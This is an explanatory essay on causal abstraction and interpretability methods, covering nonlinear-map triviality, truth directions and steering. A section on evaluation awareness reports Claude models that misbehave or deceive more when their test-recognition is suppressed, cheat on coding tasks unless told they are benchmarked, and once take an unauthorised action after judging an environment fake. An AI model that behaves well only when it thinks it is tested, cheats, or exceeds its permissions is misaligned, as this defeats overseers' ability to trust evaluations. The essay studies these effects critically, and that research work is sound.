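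Sutter and colleagues' proof repeats this construction in every layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables. It needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Do real transformers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. | There must always be unused activations left for the mixtures. | Yes. Texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. |
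| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. | Each new coordinate has to identify the input. | Almost certainly before training, and probably afterwards. |
| In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes it the clear top choice. | Each mixture needs an activation that gives the right answer. | Not always in theory, but usually in practice. |
| The network has a separate unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer. | The variables need somewhere to go. | Yes, for most algorithms that people would test. |
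| The network solves the task. | Runs without a patch must already match the algorithm. | This depends on the model and the task. |

For the second assumption, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights produces different activations for every input with probability 1. Two given inputs can produce the same activations only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers and applies to a whole layer, across all positions in the text. They conjecture that the result also holds for the vector at a single position, which is what researchers often patch. Computers round numbers, so the result isn't exactly true of a real model. But an experiment uses a finite set of prompts, and even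 with rounding, there are far more unused activations than it could need.

The assumptions therefore exclude few networks of practical interest. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the constructed map as an extreme form of overfitting.

### What flexible maps learn in practice

Sutter and colleagues tested how much of this flexibility a trained map can use. They compared groups of single units, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and nonlinear maps built from a reversible neural network. Adding layers or width to the reversible network makes the map more flexible. They mainly report accuracy on patches that they had not used to fit the map.

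Small three-layer networks learned the same-or-different task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, as in the 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the network keeps the comparisons. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

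For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The activations still contained the information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same activations. But the trained network had moved the inputs that it treats alike closer together. In the raw input, the closest pair with different values of the two comparisons was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same values. By the third layer, it was about 45 times as far apart. The nonlinear map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training examples, but when trained on 1,280,000, it could not fit more than 55% of them. A flexible map of limited size can therefore still fail, and Geiger and colleagues see this as a sign of how contrived the maps in the proof must be.

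The language-model experiments used the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Patching that variable should switch the answer to the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and assigned the variable half the dimensions of a middle layer.

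Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. They also did well, though not as well, on the trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. These models break the theorem's fifth assumption, but the construction suggests why the maps can succeed anyway. The network's own answer matters only when there is no patch. After a patch, the map can produce an activation that leads to the right answer, whether or not the network would have produced that answer on its own.

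The map needed for a perfect score became less complex as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, even before the model had been trained. A four-layer map did so at most stages, with a dip at step 1,000. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

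Two controls help separate the map's contribution from the network's. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model, so the earlier perfect score on that model had depended on names shared between training and testing. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still fairly accurate.

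The other control used networks whose algorithms were known in advance. "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" and "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)" always give the same result through different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm. Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 75% and 65% for the other one. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks. This is probably their most damaging result for nonlinear maps, because the test could not distinguish the true algorithm from the false one even in trained networks that had solved the task.

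### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers faced this problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One simple theory requires only a mapping from the object's states to the program's. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such a mapping is too easy to find. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "the first or third state" and B as "the second or fourth", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B and has therefore run the program by this standard.

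David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also preserve causal relations. A program determines what would happen from any of its states, including those that never occurred, but nothing about the rock guarantees that it would have gone from B to A under other conditions. He also required the program's states to have several components, each realised in its own part of the object, with the parts affecting one another as the components do in the program.

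Causal abstraction tests what happens under interventions on separate variables, so it looks like a precise version of this reply. But Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument. The maps in the proof give the right results for every patch between real inputs, and each variable has its own coordinate. They are less absurd than the rock only because the network has to solve the task, so it can match only algorithms that give the right answers.

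Each of these coordinates depends on the whole layer, so a defender of Chalmers could object that they are not real parts of the network. But rotated coordinates also depend on the whole layer, so anyone who accepts rotations needs some other reason to reject the maps in the proof.

### The case for linear maps

A rotation has too few parameters to store a lookup table. For a layer with 16 units it has 120, while the experiments above used over a million patches. Linear maps also gave sensible results in both cases we can check. They identified the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues had trained into each network, and their results tracked Pythia's progress on the names task. A more general reason to expect this is that the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so it can use information stored along a direction without decoding it first.

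Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and several other tasks in language models. These studies show that many variables are encoded linearly, but because their methods assume linear encoding, they would have missed variables stored in other ways.

Small networks sometimes store variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and found that a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position. For example, if vectors for the first position have length 1 and those for the second have length 0.1, the network stores "a, b" as $v_a + 0.1v_b$ and "a, a" as $1.1v_a$. In "a, a", both symbols lie on the same line, so no subspace contains only the second one. Another group reported a nonlinear representation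 of the board in a model trained on games of Othello, though later work found a linear one. Some features of language models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, need more than one dimension, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

So linear maps are a reasonable default for language models, but they can miss a real variable and don't exclude every false one. Parasite features arise even with rotations, and rotations scored above chance on untrained networks with very wide layers. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear encoding but that they cannot justify this formally. They compare the problem to an earlier debate about probes, in which researchers worried that a complex probe might learn the property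 itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues think the debate was never resolved.

### Accepting weak matches and asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. If an interventionist explanation is one that lets us control a system and work out what would happen if things were different, then even a contrived map provides one. We can use the map to find which edit to the network matches each change in the algorithm, and the network responds as predicted. They therefore keep a minimal definition of implementation that puts no limit on the map, and deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

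They illustrate the difference with a circuit that has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. $D_2$ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. Nothing uses $D_1$. But if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as "whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree", then $B_2$ always equals whether the second pair matches, and the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. Changing $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ fixed requires changing $D_2$ too, which overwrites the answer.

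In their view, such a match gives no guidance about new cases. We almost always want an explanation to tell us what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, rather than just account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes show the same relation as two faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the explanation predicts success with shapes and arrows. If the child fails at that, the state we took to represent "same" represents at most "same expression".

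Huang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025, using only linear maps. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the unfamiliar versions change details such as the currency, from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues report that locating the algorithm's variables in the network helped predict the model's behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used. This is good evidence that a located variable can help predict behaviour beyond the patches used to find it, but it doesn't show that only linear maps would have worked.

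The experiment with new names supports the same approach, since the trained model passed and the random one failed. But generalisation is not a sufficient test either. In the same-or-different task, the objects were random vectors, so the test inputs always contained new objects, and nonlinear maps still scored over 80% on random networks. A flexible map can learn to compare two vectors by itself, and the comparison will then work on new vectors too. To find out whether the network contributes anything, we also need to measure how well the map does without a trained network.

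### Meaning that does not depend on the map

We could also exclude contrived maps by first settling what the activations represent. Several philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states have content, and that an implementation must respect this content. In the lookup-table network, the numbers 1 and 3 would count as "same" only because we labeled them that way. If content instead comes from something such as what a state normally responds to or what training selected it to do, we could reject the label before running any patches.

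This would solve the problem if we had such an account for a network's intermediate states. But many theories of content appeal to causal role, and the contrived map gives its coordinates exactly the causal role that the algorithm requires. Geiger and colleagues add that the extra restriction can't come from interventionism alone, because the contrived map already allows every intervention that the algorithm describes. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes counting a state as a representation only if it plays a central part in how the system generalises. In practice, this again means testing predictions on new inputs.

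### When several explanations pass

Even a strict limit on the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. For example, a network can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on by using two hidden units. The first is on when at least one input is on, the second is on unless both are, and the output is on only when both units are. We could equally say that the second unit represents "both inputs are on", with its values reversed, and that the output requires the first unit to be on and "both inputs are on" to be false. The result of every patch fits both descriptions, even though the map uses only single units.

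These two descriptions differ only in their labels, but others differ in substance. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different subspaces of it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe this as a many-to-many relation between algorithms and circuits. This ambiguity affects researchers whether they start from a circuit or an algorithm.

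Sun and Toneva respond by addressing the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each model by altering only components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means that this comparison cannot distinguish the models, and 0 means that it always can. They tested the method on hand-written transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the names task, it was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits. The method does not require choosing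 among explanations, but making the variants requires knowing the circuit. It also compares activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so the question of linear encoding remains.

Some kinds of non-uniqueness are harmless. A concept may occupy a block of several coordinates, which two training runs may arrange differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved that the changes of coordinates guaranteed to preserve every match between blocks and concepts are the invertible changes within each block, followed by any reordering of compatible coordinates. This guarantee requires us to keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

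Mixing two blocks can break the match. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 0 or 1, each standing for its own concept, and define new coordinates

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they don't. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, which is not the same as setting $y_1$ to a constant. The first concept also depends on both new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues' circuit relied on the same kind of mixing to turn $D_1$ and $D_2$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$.

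By this criterion, a change within one block preserves every possible match, even if the change is nonlinear. A rotation that mixes two blocks is linear, but it will break at least one possible match. It may still preserve a particular one, because the mixed-in values sometimes cancel. This is a reason to edit and compare whole blocks when testing, since the individual coordinates inside them may mean nothing.

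Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between small autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their input) trained on artificial data. They kept a reference model and the four of ten others that reconstructed the data well. The error after a transferred edit was between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with 0.007 for the same edits in the reference model. The setting was favourable, because the networks' structure fit the way the data were made and the researchers had labelled examples of each concept. The theorem also assumes a correct match, so it can't be used to check whether the match is genuine. A contrived match would survive the same changes of coordinates.

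### What to report with a score

An interchange intervention accuracy means little unless readers know how hard it was to obtain. A tester should report at least the following.

- *The class of maps.* This includes whether the map was linear, how many dimensions each variable could occupy, and, for a nonlinear map, its depth and width. If a more flexible map was also tried, both scores belong in the report.
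- *How the map was fitted.* Readers need the number of training patches, the number of runs, the rule for stopping, and whether the score is the best run or the average. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the random 31-million-parameter Pythia, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped, so stopping early would have turned a perfect score into a failure. For one of five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good map even though the model had learned the task.
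- *Results on held-out inputs.* New combinations of familiar names are a weak test. The held-out set should also contain names, objects or phrasings that never occur in the training patches.
- *The score on a random network.* The comparison should use the same architecture, the same class of maps, the same amount of fitting and the same held-out inputs. Where a rival algorithm gives the same answers, the tester should fit that too. An eight-layer map scored near 100% on the 410-million-parameter Pythia at every stage of training, so only the comparison with the random network reveals that this score does not depend on anything the model learned.

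## Judging published claims about language models

Researchers rarely test every condition for a causal claim, so readers have to work out how much of the claim an experiment supports. Seven questions, drawn from Woodward's criteria and the ways edits can mislead, cover most of what they need to check.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which variable did the researchers set? | A definite quantity at a known layer and position, and a check that the edit changed it |
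| Did the edit reach the output only through that variable? | Evidence that the edit left other properties alone |
| Over what range did the relation hold? | Several strengths, including values that occur on ordinary inputs |
| Did different activation patterns with the same meaning have the same effect? | Similar results from directions or donors taken from different data |
| Did the researchers hold rival causes fixed? | Inputs on which the rival explanation predicts something different |
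| Did natural variation agree? | The same shift in output when the input changes, or when a whole activation comes from another input |
| How free was the mapping? | The number of directions, layers and strengths tried, and the result of the same search where it should fail |

An edit aimed at a noun's gender may also change its grammatical number, which is a side effect. This is a different problem from a rival cause, such as a last letter that always matches the noun's gender and could explain the result instead.

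Published papers often report little about side effects. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers seldom measure selectivity, the degree to which an explanation covers only the phenomenon of interest. Researchers tend to assume that an explanation is selective if it is faithful to the model and has few parts.

### Whether a truth direction affects answers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that large enough language models represent the truth of a simple statement along a direction, and that this direction affects their answers. They studied the now-old LLaMA-2 family and ran their main interventions on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

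Marks and Tegmark first looked for activations that affect whether the model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. They gave the model labelled statements, then had it label "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the original one. One group of activations that changed the answer was at the statement's last word and full stop. They guessed that this group stores whether the statement is true.

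They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements, $\mu^-$, from the average for true ones, $\mu^+$. They also tried logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe. They then added the direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from those of true statements. Each edit's score is the share of the gap between false and true statements that it closes, where the gap is the difference in the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For edits from false to true, a score of 1 means that the model labels the edited false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones.

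| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negated statements | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negated statements | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
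| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The top row is impressive because a direction found from sentences about cities changed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. The bottom row is a problem because its direction came from data with no factual statements, only text ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. That direction still shifted the model's answers on false statements toward "true" about as well as the direction from number comparisons did.

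Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising and suggest an explanation. Among the Spanish statements they tested, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model assigns to the text, so moving the activations towards "plausible" could have much the same effect as moving them towards "true". They had ruled out this explanation for how probes read truth from the activations, because probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. But they ran the interventions only on the ordinary Spanish statements. The most important missing test is to repeat them on the negated set ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), where the correlation is −0.89.

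The strength of the push also differs between rows. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that its own probe would see the average false statement turn into the average true one. For the difference of averages, this means adding the whole difference, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. For any other direction $u$ of length one, it means adding only

$$\big(u \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)\big)\,u,$$

which is shorter. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the push is 0.3 times as long. So part of the advantage of the difference of averages may just be that it pushes harder. The edit also applies at every activation in the group. Later layers inherit what earlier ones add, so the total push may be larger than the natural difference between true and false statements.

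| Question | Verdict on the truth direction |
|---|---|
| Variable set | Partly met. The site is clear, but a fixed push leaves different statements at different values. |
| Only through it | Not shown. The push also carries whatever else differs between the two averages. |
| Range | Not tested. The scores use one strength per direction. |
| Different patterns | Mostly met. Directions from several datasets work, though not equally well. |
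| Rival causes | Not met. Plausibility predicts nearly the same results. |
| Natural variation | Partly met. Copying activations from the Toronto run changes the answer, but it also changes the city. |
| Freedom of the mapping | Mostly met. A difference of averages leaves little to tune. |

Marks and Tegmark conclude that models compute and linearly represent truth. Their interventions support only the narrower claim that, in two models, a direction related to both truth and plausibility affects how the model labels simple statements. They acknowledge that they also cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

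*From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a test that adds a truth direction to make a model answer "Yes" to a false statement, and removes the direction to make it answer "No" to a true one. Removing the direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, so the second prediction assumes that zero means "false". If true statements have a component of 1 and false ones −1, removal leaves the activation halfway between them, and we should expect the model to be uncertain. If the values are 5 and 3, removal pushes the activation well past the value for false statements. A reader needs to know the values before the intervention to judge whether a "No" counts as a success.

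Other studies cast doubt on whether a single truth direction exists. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts earlier findings by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge correctness changed the directions and how well probes transferred. A claim to have found a truth direction therefore applies to the particular layer, task and prompt tested.

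*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a permutation test to correct for choosing the best of many layers. The test compares the reported result with the result of the same search when the labels are shuffled so that they carry no information.

This evidence does not show whether models use the truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, explicitly leaves the question open. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why models might use them. In its toy setting, each text contains two facts, which are either both correct or both random. A model that has just seen a wrong fact should therefore be less confident when predicting the next one. A one-layer network learned a truth direction and used it, through its normalisation step, to adjust its confidence. If large models work similarly,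 the direction may represent the reliability of the text more than the truth of a sentence, and the usual test statements would not distinguish the two.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

AI developers test whether their models misbehave, but a model may behave better because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an attempt to measure this effect by steering the model to inhibit its internal representations of evaluation awareness. Researchers then examined its behaviour in honeypot scenarios, which stage an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations.

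Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. In February 2026, inhibition led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Inhibition also made Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour slightly worse. Deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models when researchers inhibited the same three contrastive vectors, which come from comparing activations on contrasting sets of text.

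These results support the claim that the vectors affect behaviour. Showing that this effect occurs because the vectors represent being tested is harder. Prompts that look like tests also tend to be artificial, morally loaded and full of temptations, so a vector computed from them might represent caution as well as being tested. Suppressing caution would increase misbehaviour whether or not the model represented its situation as a test.

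Random-vector controls can't exclude caution as the explanation, because a random vector is very unlikely to represent it. A better control would be a caution vector, computed by comparing risky and harmless requests that look equally realistic. Using three vectors helps with the question about different patterns only if they come from sufficiently different contrasts. If all three compare staged text with realistic text, they may share the same confounder.

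Comparing effect sizes between models is also risky, because the same procedure may suppress the representation almost completely in one model and only partly in another. A larger rise in deception could then mean that the edit worked better, rather than that the model depends more on recognising tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 analyzes internal states by reading representations of being tested, without steering them. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In one simulated conversation, the model spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's activations included "a reward-model scoring example".

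A description of a model's activations is evidence about what information they carry, not about how the model uses it. The difference matters because, in Anthropic's own examples, the model sometimes apparently recognised a test and behaved well, and sometimes apparently thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. We can't estimate how common each pattern is from these examples, because most of the transcripts came from a set that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

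For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic scored how far recognition of a test influenced the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A judge model makes this causal judgement from a transcript and an investigator's findings, without comparing the run with one in which the awareness is absent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair by Woodward's minimal criterion, because the 43% measures how often the judge saw a connection, not how often the choice would have been different without the awareness.

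Changing the prompt provides some of the missing comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), also on LessWrong, peralice gave models a coding task that encourages cheating. Some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

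This intervention changes the input, so it avoids unnatural activations, and the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. But the line can affect the model in several ways. It tells the model that it is in a test, and it also hints that somebody cares about behaviour, which might discourage cheating even in real work. A comparison line saying that a supervisor reviews agents' behaviour in production would help separate these effects. The result covers one environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

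The most informative next experiment would combine the two methods by running the task with and without the line, each with and without inhibiting the representation. If the line works by making Fable 5.2 represent the task as a test, inhibition should remove most of the gap between 34% and 7%. If both rates rise but the gap remains, the line probably works some other way, though researchers would also have to check that the inhibition succeeded, since later layers can restore what an edit removes. Natural language descriptions of later activations would help with that check.

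Until someone runs such a test, we can reasonably conclude only that some vectors associated with being tested affect misbehaviour in several Claude models. We don't yet know how much of the effect comes from recognising a test, or how much it distorts safety results. The prompt experiment suggests that the answer for one model may not hold for the next.

### A direction that is easy to read but steers badly

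In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have one general truth direction or separate ones for different subjects. They collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two unusual kinds of lying. In one, a model changes its answer to please the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to act dishonestly, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

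On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four but almost entirely failed on the two unusual kinds, scoring about 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on all of these kinds did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though most probes fail to find it. These results are good evidence that a probe can read such a direction from the model's representations.

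They then tested what the directions do, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They first extracted general directions, removed them from the activations, and fitted further directions to single domains. Next, they added each direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15, multiplied by −2. The test used 1,024 factual questions. For each one they compared the right answer with a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

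$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer}).$$

The 14 domain-specific directions changed the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by an average of +0.05, which multiplies the odds by 1.05. The general direction changed the log-odds by −0.07, which multiplies the odds by 0.93. On the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the right answer most strongly, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

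Ying and colleagues conclude that the model uses the domain-specific directions, and that the general direction may not help make the model's answers truthful. They suggest that general directions are good for monitoring a model but not for steering it. One possible reason is that a general direction is a blend of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

The numbers don't quite support this contrast. An unused direction should have an effect near zero, but the general direction's effect is consistent and, on average, slightly larger than that of the specific directions, though it has the wrong sign. It is therefore also a cause of the output by the minimal criterion. Ying and colleagues offer another explanation that fits better, which is that the general direction also carries information about flattering the user. The direction specific to flattery lowered performance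 even more.

It is also unclear whether the gap between right and wrong answers should grow or shrink. Ying and colleagues added the same vector whichever answer they were scoring. If later layers read "this is true" from the general direction, the vector should affect right and wrong answers alike, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to grow. Marks and Tegmark's task doesn't have this problem, because shifting activations towards "true" should make the word TRUE more likely.

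A change in general confidence could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an edit multiplies all the logits by 1.02. A log-probability difference of 5 between right and wrong answers would rise by 0.10, while a difference of 1 would rise by only 0.02. Ying and colleagues found the same trend, with the largest effect where the model was already confident and a tiny one where it favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions also worked by making wrong answers less likely, without making right ones more likely. These findings don't prove that the edits only changed confidence, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. It would help to check whether the same edits sharpen predictions on text that is neither true nor false.

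Their analysis of probes suggests a more general reason why reading and steering can come apart. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its readings. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, with a measure that counts each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

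$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Steering with a probe's vector adds the whole vector, including parts that barely affect the probe's readings. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The probes $(0.1, 0.995)$ and $(0.1, -0.995)$ give almost the same readings, and their cosine weighted by the activations' covariance is 0.98. But their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so as steering vectors they point in nearly opposite directions. Adding twice the first one moves the activation by 0.2 along the first axis and by 1.99 along the second, which is 199 times the usual variation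 there. The model's response is therefore weak evidence about the property that the probe reads.

This may also affect the comparison between general and specific directions. Ying and colleagues used the same multiplier for both, but they derived the specific directions from what remained after removing the general ones. If activations naturally vary less along the specific directions, the same push takes the model further outside its normal range. Scaling each push to the natural difference in activations between true and false statements along that direction would make the comparison fairer.

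The study limits the freedom of the mapping by testing steering on questions that were not used to find the directions. It tries many directions, but it reports only one steering strength and compares the general direction with specific ones rather than random ones. The random comparison matters a great deal here because the average effects are only 0.05 and −0.07, and a few random directions might have effects as large. A more decisive experiment would have the same model label statements from every domain as true or false, shift its activations both ways along each direction by several naturally occurring amounts, and separately copy whole activations between matched true and false statements. If copying whole activations changed the labels but steering along the general direction still did not, the case that the model relies on something else would be much stronger.
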